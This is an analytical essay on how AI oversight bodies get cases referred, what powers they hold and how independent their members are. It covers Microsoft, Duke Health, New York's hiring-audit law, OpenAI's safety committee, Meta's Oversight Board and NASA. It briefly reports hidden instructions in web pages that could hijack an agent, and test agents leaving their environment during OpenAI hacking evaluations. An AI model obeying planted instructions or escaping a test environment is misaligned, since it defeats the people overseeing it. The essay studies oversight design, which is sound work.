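Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, shows how use-based and capability-based triggers for review can overlap. It went to a Sensitive Uses review because of what it could do as an agent, although scheduling a meeting is not in itself a sensitive use. Reviewers and Microsoft's internal attack-testing team identified several risks, including hidden instructions in web pages or documents that could hijack the agent. The released product asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission. It also refuses to assess individual employees' performance. Microsoft's account does not separate the limits that reviewers demanded from those the product team had already planned.

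The totals have the same limitation, because they count cases handled rather than cases refused or changed. An older article, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* (2023), reported Microsoft's statement that it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications. Without a number, outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, covers a wider range of tools. It requires every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care to be registered with its oversight programme for Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS), according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. This includes machine learning models and also formulas and rules that clinicians agreed on from experience and the medical literature, so a developer can't avoid registration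 by arguing that a tool is too simple to count as AI.

Once registered, a tool goes through a series of checkpoints. According to Duke Health, the ABCDS committee evaluates tools from development or purchase through testing, demonstration and deployment, and continues to monitor them in use. Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists the evidence a team can supply for one checkpoint, including a training plan for staff, screenshots of what clinicians will see and a fact sheet on the model. The reviewers may also require a protocol approved by a research ethics board before anyone uses the tool on patients.

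*A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reported that Duke's programme was managing 52 models by August 2022. The register has probably grown since, given how quickly hospitals have taken up AI. The figure shows that tools reach the committee, but not how many of them the committee changed or stopped, so there is better evidence for the referral system than for the committee's influence on decisions.

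Duke's approach of registering everything suits an organisation with dozens or perhaps hundreds of tools, each of which might hurt a patient. At a company that releases thousands of features a year, it would give reviewers more than they could handle, so some filter like Microsoft's is hard to avoid. The design of that filter is then one of the most important decisions in the oversight system, and the people who write its questions need to know what the oversight body is worried about.

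### When the people who want to go ahead decide that no review is needed

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models. On paper, models that crossed agreed capability thresholds needed a review before their first release or what Microsoft calls "downstream deployment". Microsoft says GPT-4 was among the models reviewed.

Before that, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 with some users in India through Bing without the safety board's approval, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not told the company's directors. This account comes from Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises. In the winter of 2022, Altman also told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that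 it had approved only one.

The summary does not explain why the India test went ahead, but the arrangement had two weak points. A product team can easily treat a limited trial as an experiment rather than a deployment, even when members of the public are using the system. And when two companies share an oversight body, each can assume the other has made the referral. A better rule would have made the model's first contact with anyone outside the two companies the trigger for referral, and required whichever company ran the test to refer it.

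The second episode came to light in video testimony shown in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked under oath whether Altman was telling the truth. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. She then made sure that the model went through the review, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*.

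Altman took the stand the following week, and Musk's lawyers cited Murati's testimony in attacking his credibility. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes his general answer: "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Murati's testimony is good evidence that the two accounts differed, since she was under oath and had spoken to both men. It is weaker evidence about why, because Altman could have misunderstood the lawyers. The reason hardly matters for the design of an oversight body. The model was reviewed because one executive distrusted what she had heard and checked it, though no rule seems to have required her to. If she had been less suspicious, the model might not have been reviewed.

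A simple rule would remove most of this risk. Only the oversight body, or a lawyer writing to it directly, could grant an exemption, and the body would keep a list of exemptions with the reasons. A spoken assurance from the chief executive, honest or not, would then not be enough to exempt a decision.

New York City's Local Law 144 has a similar problem on a larger scale. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, and to publish the results. It covers a tool only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains. Under the city's narrow interpretation, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from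 other factors. An employer whose recruiters look at the score alongside the CV can therefore decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, and it does not have to tell anyone.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit has no such tool, has judged its tool exempt, or is ignoring its duty, so the low numbers do not prove that most of these employers broke the law.

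A regulator could in principle find out by asking, but New York's did this poorly. In a December 2025 audit, the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the responsible agency handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city agency had found one. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for the whole city, but the difference suggests that the agency's reviews missed most of what a more careful reviewer would have questioned.

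The auditors also criticised the agency for doing little to look for violations itself, and the agency agreed to adopt most of their recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Complaints are an especially weak trigger here because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them.

An organisation can avoid New York's problem by requiring departments to record every decision that a tool is not covered. Each department would list the tools it uses and give a one-sentence reason for any it considers exempt. The oversight body could then check a random sample of the exemptions. If a quarter of the sample were wrong, the body would know roughly how much it was missing, which it cannot learn from the cases it receives.

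### Why the date of the review matters

A referral can also arrive too late to be much use. Suppose reviewers find a flaw with a 10% chance of causing $50 million of harm, for an expected cost of $5 million. At the design stage, cancelling the project wastes perhaps $1 million of work, so they should cancel it. Six months later, the company has announced the product and signed contracts, and cancelling would cost $20 million. Reviewers who weigh the same flaw just as honestly and carefully would now let the product through, because the company made refusal much more expensive before asking for their opinion.

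Pressure on the reviewers grows in the same way. OpenAI released its model GPT-4o in May 2024. Before safety testing began, leaders had set the launch date and the company had invited staff to a launch party. The testing took one week. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the Washington Post, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Because the model was tested, this case would appear as a success in a count of referrals.

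Late referral is a particular risk in custom work, because a salesperson may promise a system to a customer before any reviewer hears of it. Microsoft's caseload includes well over a hundred custom systems a year, and these are a good place to look for late referrals. One remedy is to state in writing that every such promise is conditional on the review, so that a refusal does not break a contract.

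An oversight body cannot review everything at the start, because there is nothing to test yet. A team proposing a diagnostic tool can describe its purpose in the first month but cannot yet say how often it will miss a tumour. Duke's checkpoints split the review, so that an early one can settle whether the hospital should want such a tool at all and later ones can examine test results. This works only if the later checkpoints can still reject the tool, so nobody should promise clinicians a start date when it has passed only the first.

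Gradual release also makes it easier to stop, because withdrawing a product from a small group is cheaper and less embarrassing than withdrawing it from everyone. Microsoft offered Copilot Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. It opened Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, to selected adult users in the United States first. The first stage still needs its own referral, though, or the company repeats the mistake of the India test.

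### When a change should reopen an approval

An approval applies to a particular system in a particular role, and both can change. Erpenbach argued in *Board Oversight of AI*, a July 2026 post on a University of Oxford law blog, that a system can keep its approval and its place on the risk register while its practical role "quietly changes". A tool brought in to support decisions may in effect start making them, because staff defer to its output and sign off as a formality. One approved to summarise documents may end up ranking them. A vendor's routine update may also change how a system behaves, and nobody reviews it again because the original approval still stands.

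Erpenbach recommends treating significant model updates, changes of provider and new connections to other software as events that may reopen approval. At each review, the board should also ask what the system is doing now and who relies on it. The argument relies on plausible examples and gives no data on how often approved systems drift. OpenAI's restart of its hacking evaluations in July 2026 does fit the recommendation, because it was the sort of event that should have reopened an approval.

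It is hard to decide which changes to an approved tool should prompt another review. Some vendors update their models every few weeks, and a body that re-examined each update would have time for little else. The body can instead record the facts each approval depended on and reopen the decision when one of them changes. Duke's checkpoint form partly does this. Teams have to document changes that could affect how regulators treat a tool, such as changes to its inputs, interface, recommended thresholds or the decisions it supports.

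Changing a tool's alert threshold can change how it affects people. For example, a program might score 1,000 hospital patients a day for their risk of a dangerous infection. At the approved threshold, it flags 50 patients, 20 of whom are ill. A manager worried about missed cases lowers the threshold, and the program now flags 150 patients, 28 of whom are ill. It finds eight more sick patients, but the share of false alerts rises from three in five to about four in five, and busy nurses may start to ignore them. The software is still the version the committee approved, so a rule that covered only new versions would not apply to this change.

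New features are easier to spot. Microsoft put a feature that lets its Copilot assistant remember users across conversations through a Sensitive Uses review, according to one of the company's published case studies. The product already existed, but storing what people tell it raises privacy questions that the original version did not.

Growing reliance is much harder to catch, because it happens without any event that could trigger a referral. Recruiters might gradually stop reading the CVs that the software scored badly, for example. Organisations therefore need scheduled checks as well as event triggers. Someone could count every six months how often recruiters overrule the software's score. If the rate fell from 15% in the first year to 1% in the third, the software would have far more influence over who gets a job than when the company approved it, whether because it had improved or because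 recruiters had stopped exercising any judgement.

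## The power to advise, amend, approve or stop

An oversight body's decision rights are its formal powers over the decisions that reach it. Suppose a review committee learns that the CV-scoring software its company wants to buy rejects too many qualified women. Depending on its rights, the committee could send the head of recruitment a critical memo, require that a person read every rejected CV, or withhold an approval that the purchase needs. If recruiters already use the software, the committee might be able to order them to stop. These rights mainly affect the last term in the formula, the chance that an objection holds.

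### A ladder of decision rights

The rights form a rough ladder, from giving an opinion to halting work already under way.

| Right | What the body can do | If the body stays silent | How managers can blunt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion | The plan goes ahead | Thank the members and carry on |
| Advise and get an answer | Give an opinion that managers must answer in writing | The plan goes ahead | Reply in vague terms |
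| Delay | Hold the plan until more information arrives | The plan goes ahead | Send the information just before the launch |
| Amend | Attach conditions, such as more testing or a narrower use | The plan goes ahead as proposed | Meet the conditions on paper only |
| Approve | Withhold a permission that the plan needs | The plan waits | Argue that the plan falls outside the rule |
| Stop | Halt something already approved or running | The work continues | Keep the members from hearing about problems |

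An oversight body can hold several of these powers at once, and a stronger power does not always give it more influence. For example, the power to stop a decision is of little use if the body can meet only when the company calls a meeting.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier argued in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that a board's decisions can be legally binding if the board is a separate legal entity and has a contract with the company. Even then, the board cannot force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breach of contract. They thought legally binding decisions were very difficult, if not impossible, to arrange for a board inside the company. Such a board has to rely on good relations with managers or directors. Its members can also resign in protest, and staff can threaten to leave, which puts serious pressure on a company short of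 talent.

The contract or charter also has to specify who can override the body. Schuett and colleagues describe one option, in which the company's directors can overrule the ethics board only with the same voting majority as the board's. If 8 of 11 board members vote against a release, a company with seven directors would need six of them to overrule the objection, because five of seven is a slightly smaller majority. US rules on research with human subjects are stricter. A university's officials may turn down a study that its review board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has rejected.

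In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose these review boards as a model for AI. They want universities, funders and others to create binding vetoes over military and other abusive uses of AI research. A veto would cover the transfer and deployment of research but would not restrict inquiry or publication. Only predefined thresholds would trigger it, such as credible military integration or surveillance aimed at marginalised groups, and there would be appeals and protection against retaliation. These limits address the worry that members could block whatever they dislike, but they also prevent a board from vetoing a danger that nobody put on the list.

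The evidence that such vetoes work comes from other fields. Research review boards see a study before it starts, when it is still easy to change, and a US institution without a functioning board can lose its federal research money. But the boards consider only risks to the people in the study and have no say over what others later do with the findings. Sahoo and colleagues also concede that boards can end up serving institutional interests.

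The paper's small mathematical model adds little to the case. In the model, about 13% of responsibility in a chain of six actors is enforceable without a veto, and 100% with one. The 100% figure is an assumption, because the model treats responsibility as fully enforceable wherever a veto exists. Real managers can bypass a body that holds a veto, or bargain with it.

### What silence means

The default is what happens if the body does nothing or refuses. American drug regulation uses opposite defaults for trials and sales when the regulator does not respond. A company that wants to start testing a new drug on people files an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. These trials involve relatively few people under close observation. The company cannot sell the drug, which millions might take, until the FDA approves it.

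If managers can proceed unless the oversight body objects, its members have to notice a problem, agree on it and act before the deadline, while managers need only wait. When managers need the body's approval to proceed, they have to provide enough evidence to get it. That gives them a reason to answer questions quickly, and it protects the organisation when the members are busy or cannot decide.

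The default also changes the effect of voting rules. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring a large majority can bias a board towards inaction. Suppose a committee of seven needs five votes to act, and four members oppose a release while three support it. The release cannot go ahead if it needs the committee's approval, but the four opponents are too few to stop it if it goes ahead by default.

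Blocking projects until a committee approves them can cause long delays. Suppose the committee can review ten projects a month and receives fourteen. The queue grows by four a month, and after a year 48 projects are waiting, some of them useful and harmless. Letting projects proceed by default would avoid the queue, but four a month would go unreviewed. If the committee keeps the strict default, managers will press for exemptions, possibly with good reason. An organisation can limit the problem by keeping that default for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as letting anyone download a powerful model, and allowing small changes to proceed unless a member objects within a week.

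Approvals can also expire. If permission to use the CV software lapses after a year, the recruiters must make the case for it again or stop using it. Requiring renewal helps the committee notice gradual changes in use that no single event would bring to its attention.

### Bargaining in the shadow of a refusal

The power of a veto depends on what would happen after a refusal. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) models referendums in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept it or fall back on a fixed amount. In this model, the worse the fallback is for the voters, the more the officials can get them to accept. The same reasoning applies to a committee that can only approve or reject management's plan.

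Suppose management wants to release a model with no further testing, and the committee wants eight more weeks. The committee considers too little testing dangerous and needless delay a loss to users, and it minds each week of difference from eight equally in either direction. Management makes a single offer of x weeks. If the committee refuses, the release slips by q weeks, perhaps because the company misses its launch window. The committee accepts if the offer is at least as close to eight weeks as the result of refusing:

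|x − 8| ≤ |q − 8|

Management offers the smallest x that meets this condition. If a refusal leads to 13 weeks of testing, that is five more than the eight the committee wants, so the committee accepts any offer of three weeks or more, and management offers three. If a refusal leads to 26 weeks, that is 18 too many, whereas no testing is only eight too few, so the committee accepts an offer of zero.

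| Committee's right | Result of a refusal | Extra testing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | No effect | 0 weeks |
| Yes or no | 2-week delay | 2 weeks |
| Yes or no | 8-week delay | 8 weeks |
| Yes or no | 13-week delay | 3 weeks |
| Yes or no | 26-week delay | 0 weeks |
| Amend | Not needed | 8 weeks |

If a refusal would delay the launch by between 8 and 16 weeks, each extra week of delay reduces the testing by a week. At 16 weeks or more, the veto achieves no more than advice would. A committee that can only block a launch may therefore constrain management less than one that can add a condition to the plan.

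In this model the committee never refuses, because management always offers just enough to win approval. A committee with no refusals on record may therefore have obtained three weeks of extra testing, eight weeks, or none.

The numbers are invented, and the result rests on strong assumptions. One is that the committee minds a week of needless delay as much as a week of missing tests. If it minds the delay only half as much, a refusal that delays the launch by 13 weeks secures five and a half weeks of testing instead of three, and a refusal must delay the launch by 24 weeks before the committee gives in completely. The model also covers only one offer and one launch. A committee that expects to review many more launches might refuse a poor offer now to get better ones later. Finally, the model assumes that management knows exactly what the committee wants. If management were unsure, it might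 offer a few extra weeks to be safe, or offer too few and provoke a refusal.

The amendment result also depends on the committee's competence. It assumes that eight weeks is the right amount of testing, that management cannot override the condition and that somebody can check whether the testing was done well. Members who understand little about the system could demand eight weeks of useless tests. Approving or rejecting a system takes less expertise, which is a reason to keep a veto alongside the power to set conditions.

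### What OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can do

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has both kinds of power on paper. The fullest public statement of them is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed in October 2025 so that the state would not object to its restructuring. The restructuring turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of the original nonprofit. Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the agreement concern safety decisions:

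- Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security matters, leaving aside shareholders' financial interests. The rule also covers the committee's own decisions.
- Paragraph 9 places the committee in the nonprofit and has it oversee safety and security practices in both the development and the deployment of models. A contract between the nonprofit and the company is to give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area.
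- Paragraph 10 keeps the committee's chair off the company's board but lets the chair observe all its meetings. The chair also receives the information that the company's directors regularly get, and anything else they get about AI safety and security.
- Paragraph 11 confirms the committee's power to require mitigation measures, up to halting a release. The nonprofit must tell the Attorney General in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

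Under the bargaining model, paragraph 11 may be the most valuable of these because a power to require mitigation measures lets the committee amend a plan. It can ask for eight weeks of testing without threatening to cancel the launch.

In 2023, according to Schuett and colleagues, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board whose decisions could bind a company. OpenAI's committee belongs to the nonprofit, which is legally separate from the company the committee oversees. The contract in paragraph 9 can therefore bind the company to the committee's decisions, which avoids the difficulty with internal boards. However, the nonprofit would have to enforce that contract against a company it controls, and most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

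The extent of the committee's power over testing is less certain. Paragraph 9 covers development, but the only drastic measure named in paragraph 11 is halting a release, which would not have stopped the hacking evaluations of summer 2026. To stop those, the committee would have had to halt a test or refuse permission to restart it on 7 July. It may well have that power, since a pause in testing is a mitigation measure in the ordinary sense. But paragraph 9 also ties the approval right to "current practice" before the restructuring, and someone who has not seen the contract or observed the practice cannot tell which internal decisions need the committee's approval.

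Other people usually decide before the committee does. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving deployment, evaluating further or strengthening protections, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leaders then make the final decision. In practice, this is the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The committee oversees their decisions.

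The advisory group makes recommendations, Altman decides, and the committee can require something stricter. This arrangement is weakest when Altman rejects the group's advice, because the committee can correct him only if it learns of the rejection in time. The group should therefore send every rejected recommendation straight to the committee before the release goes ahead.

The main evidence that the committee uses its powers is still Zico Kolter's May 2026 testimony that it twice formally requested a delay and that its requests for data caused other delays.

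OpenAI probably waits for the committee's review by default before it releases a major model, since the committee's requests for data have delayed launches. Executives may also have waited out of caution, without a rule requiring it. The committee can request data often because a request is easier to make than a formal objection and may delay a launch by only a week or two.

Kolter spoke of requesting delays, although the memorandum allows the committee to require them. The wording may be accidental, or the committee may prefer to negotiate. The lack of pushback he described could mean that the company respects the committee or that the committee asks only for what it expects to get. His testimony came two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so it provides no evidence about the committee's part in the decisions that led to the attack.

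In September 2026 Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI as compliant with paragraph 11 because of this testimony, but only as "presumed compliant" with paragraph 9, since the company had disclosed nothing about the contract. Besides asking when and why the committee delayed releases and what it knew before the attack on Hugging Face, the campaign raises questions about the reach of its powers:

- How does OpenAI define "safety and security" decisions?
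- Did the committee review OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon?
- Will its contractual rights survive if OpenAI sells shares to the public?

The definition matters most because it determines when the committee's other rights apply. If OpenAI treats a military contract as an ordinary commercial deal, the committee has no right to approve it, and the rule against considering shareholders' interests does not apply. The campaign wants OpenAI to publish the relevant parts of the contract and the September 2024 resolution in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority.

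OpenAI has some good reasons for secrecy. Committee members may speak more freely in private, and the details of a dangerous capability could help attackers. Those reasons do not apply to the contract, because its definitions of the committee's powers need not disclose anything about a model. Until OpenAI publishes those definitions, critics can fairly doubt how much power the committee has. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment one year after the agreement, concludes that the committee "technically exists on paper", partly because of doubts about its staffing. That verdict is too harsh if Kolter's account is true.

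OpenAI's reports on progress towards its mission could settle some of this. Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires the company to publish one at least once a year. According to the Not For Private Gain campaign, it had not done so by early September 2026, although the first year did not end until late October. The report need not mention the committee or disclose any delays, so the campaign has asked for a full account of how the committee used its authority.

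Anthropic's trust can appoint a majority of the company's directors, but Stokel-Walker found that the share prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

### Binding rulings on single cases at Meta

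A body can have binding powers over decisions that matter little. Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, many of which Meta's automated systems make. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations but does not have to adopt them.

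The case of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, shows the difference between the Oversight Board's power to overrule Meta and its power to advise it. In January 2023 he threatened political opponents with violence in a Facebook video, which Meta left up. The board overruled Meta in June, and Meta took the video down. The board also urged Meta to suspend his accounts for six months, a much heavier penalty, but Meta declined.

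In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had implemented about three-quarters of its more than 300 recommendations. This is a high rate for advice, and it suggests that a duty to reply in public has some effect. But in this figure, a request for a clearer rule counts as much as a request to suspend a head of government. The board may also have learned to recommend what Meta will accept, and Meta might have made some of the changes anyway.

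The board's binding rulings are too few to affect much content on their own. It decides at most dozens of cases a year, while Meta said that in December 2024 it was removing millions of pieces of content every day. Meta can extend a ruling's effect by applying it to similar posts, but the charter requires it only to consider whether that is feasible.

Meta has made its largest changes through policy. In January 2025 it loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and for publishing no information about any prior study of their effects on human rights, but it could not reverse them.

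A hospital could easily make the same mistake by letting its AI committee order a second reading of any patient's scan but only suggest a different alert threshold for the software. The committee could help patients whose cases reached it, but the software would keep missing the same kind of tumour in everyone else. Binding power over the threshold would help many more patients, even if the committee had no say over individual scans.

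### When advice is enough

There is a reasonable case for giving an oversight body no veto. Teams may consult a body earlier and tell it more if it cannot block their project, which would make its members more likely to see a bad plan and notice what is wrong with it. An advisory role also leaves responsibility with the people who will run the system. Schuett and colleagues point out that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board to do it. Managers sometimes listen to people who cannot overrule them, as when concerns from OpenAI's researchers delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The drawback is that managers can ignore advice, and they gain most from doing so when the most money is at stake.

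Clinical trials provide the most encouraging example. A data monitoring committee is a small group of independent experts, mainly doctors and statisticians, who examine a trial's results while the trial is running. FDA guidance from 2006 describes the committee as an adviser to the sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision but usually follows the committee's advice.

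In 1989, for example, such a committee was monitoring the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs that doctors were already giving to heart attack patients to prevent irregular heartbeats. After an average of ten months, 7.7% of the patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those on a placebo. The committee recommended stopping both drugs, and the US government institute sponsoring the trial did so.

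Sponsors listen to the committee partly because it knows more than they do. In most trials, only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports see the results for each treatment separately. A sponsor that wanted to continue against the committee's advice would have no better information to justify the decision. At an AI developer, however, the staff normally know far more about a model than an oversight committee does.

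The sponsor has also agreed in advance to rules for stopping, which are necessary because repeated checks produce false alarms. If researchers check the data five times as they accumulate, and stop as soon as a difference passes the usual 5% test, they have about a 14% chance of finding an effect for a drug that does nothing. One common rule is to stop early for benefit only if a difference that large would arise by luck less than once in a thousand trials. Committees often accept weaker evidence when the drug seems to be doing harm. Because the sponsor helped to write the rules, it cannot easily dismiss a recommendation that follows them.

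Other bodies can also use their powers to back the committee's advice. The FDA can order a trial to halt, and a research ethics board can withdraw its approval. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in its US trial. The monitoring committee could not veto the announcement, but it told US officials, whom the company could not ignore, that the company might have used outdated data. The officials made the concern public, and two days later AstraZeneca published a revised figure of 76%.

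Data monitoring committees are therefore good evidence that advice can constrain decisions when the advisers have privileged information and outside backing, but not that advice is enough on its own. A developer could recreate some of these conditions for a dangerous test. Before a hacking evaluation, for example, it could agree with an independent group that the test will pause if any agent reaches the open internet, give the group direct access to the agents' logs and allow it to report a broken agreement to a regulator. The developer would then find it very awkward to carry on, even if the group had no formal veto. If the regulator has no power over such tests, or the developer can edit the logs before the group sees them, the group itself should have the right to stop the test.

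## Who appoints, pays and removes the members

A right to stop a dangerous test does little good if the people who hold it are afraid to use it. The third term in the formula is the chance that a body objects once its members have seen a fault, which depends largely on what members would lose by objecting.

An oversight body can depend on its organisation through appointment, removal, pay, budget, members' careers and shared board seats. Asking about each of these separately is more informative than the usual question of whether the body is "independent". For example, a retired professor on a hospital's AI committee may need nothing from the hospital for her career and still keep her seat only as long as the chief executive likes her.

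### Six kinds of dependence

An executive who picks the members can shape later decisions without putting pressure on anyone. Suppose a hospital's head of digital services wants more AI software and fills the committee with colleagues who agree. They will approve most of it because they believe in it. Letting nurses or patients' groups choose some of the members makes it harder to fill the committee with allies, though those members may argue for their group's interests instead of weighing the risks.

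The power to remove members matters once they have a case to decide. If the head of digital services can dismiss a member at any time, that member has to weigh each objection against the risk of losing the seat. Fixed terms give better protection, provided nobody can cut them short except for misconduct. Members on short renewable terms face the same risk each time their term runs out.

Google's management had the power to appoint and remove an entire council. In March 2019 the company announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before its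 first meeting. The council had not yet objected to anything, so this was not retaliation. But Google had chosen the members without winning its staff's support, and it could abolish the council on its own when the choice became embarrassing.

A fee of $50,000 a year matters much more to a member who lives on it than to a wealthy executive. Shares are worse than fees because their value can depend on the decision under review. If a delay would cut the share price by 5%, voting for it would cost a member with $2 million in shares $100,000. Paying nothing limits membership to people who are rich or have little time to give. A fixed fee that the managers under review cannot change avoids most of these problems.

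An oversight body also needs a secure source of money for work such as hiring staff and commissioning tests. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing its seven astronauts, because foam had struck and damaged a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff depended on the programmes they were supposed to check for their funding. Shuttle managers could therefore influence how much checking took place, and they had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter.

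The board proposed an independent technical authority for the shuttle, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". Only this authority could grant waivers from technical requirements, and it would decide which events counted as anomalous. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, such an authority could have decided whether agents leaving their test environment was an anomaly or normal behaviour.

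Career pressure falls most heavily on employees. If someone on a management review committee blocks a colleague's launch, that colleague may later decide their promotion. Having someone outside the department under review decide the reviewers' pay and promotion can reduce this pressure. Outside members can face career pressure too. For example, an academic who advises an AI developer may hope for a research grant or early access to its models.

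The sixth dependence arises when one person sits on two boards, one of which is meant to check the other. A director who approved a plan on one board must then judge it afresh on the board that oversees it. Even an honest director will find it hard to see a serious fault in a decision they recently thought was sound.

### Voting rules, quorum and dissent

Voting rules determine how much damage a few dependent members can do. Suppose a committee has five members, and each of them would vote against a seriously flawed project 70% of the time. Two of them then come to depend on the project's manager, which lowers their figure to 30%. Suppose also that before this happened each member would mistakenly have voted against a harmless project 10% of the time. If the members vote independently, the committee objects this often:

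| Votes needed to object | Flawed project, no dependent members | Flawed project, two dependent members | Harmless project, no dependent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 98.7% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 58% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 53% | 21% | 0.05% |

Letting any one member's objection hold up a project almost cancels the effect of the two dependent members, but it also holds up two in five harmless projects. A committee could therefore let any one member demand more information, which is a small burden, and require three votes to refuse a project. The numbers are invented, and real members influence one another. If the others tend to follow the chair, the chair's dependence matters far more than the table shows.

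A quorum is the number of members who must attend for a vote to count. If a committee of seven has a quorum of four and decides by a majority of those present, three people can approve a project, perhaps on a day when the project's critics are away. A higher quorum prevents this, but it gives supporters a reason to miss the meeting if the project would go ahead without a vote. The committee can remove that incentive with a rule that a meeting without a quorum postpones the project as well as the vote.

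Members who lose a vote should be able to send written reasons to whoever can override the committee. An executive who goes ahead then knows a warning is on file. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recorded their objections to launching the shuttle Discovery because they feared foam might again come off its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, launched it anyway, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, although that does not settle who was right. Griffin had to take personal responsibility for overruling two named officials.

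When a committee records votes by name, a member who fears the chief executive may prefer to say nothing. The committee can start with a secret ballot to find out how many members have doubts, and then ask for written reasons. Knowing that someone else has doubts makes it easier to speak. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after hearing a group of actors agree on a wrong answer, and they went along with the actors about 37% of the time. One ally who gave the right answer cut this by roughly three-quarters. Judging lines among strangers differs greatly from delaying a product launch, but the result is a reason to appoint at least two outside members rather than one.

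### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole company, and investors could neither appoint nor remove them. On 17 November four of the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Three of the four held no shares in the company, while the fourth, co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had a financial stake.

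Nobody had the legal power to reverse the board's decision to remove Altman, but nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor and main supplier of computing power. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Other investors also pressed for his return, and many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the directors had held out, they would have controlled a company with almost no employees. Altman returned four days after his removal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

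In terms of the formula, the directors saw what they took to be a fault and objected, but the objection did not hold. Their legal independence from investors left them free to act but did not give them the support they needed. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but without a full inquiry or advance notice to the people whose support mattered. Advance notice would have given Altman time to organise, but the directors might have kept more of the staff on their side if they had published specific evidence on the first day.

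The crisis tested safety oversight less directly than people often suppose. Stokel-Walker notes that the review found a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. OpenAI's new leadership commissioned the review and the public saw only a summary, so some doubt about the directors' motive is reasonable. The two explanations also overlap, because directors will have trouble overseeing safety if they cannot trust what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews. For example, Altman gave the directors an inaccurate account of what the joint safety board with Microsoft had approved.

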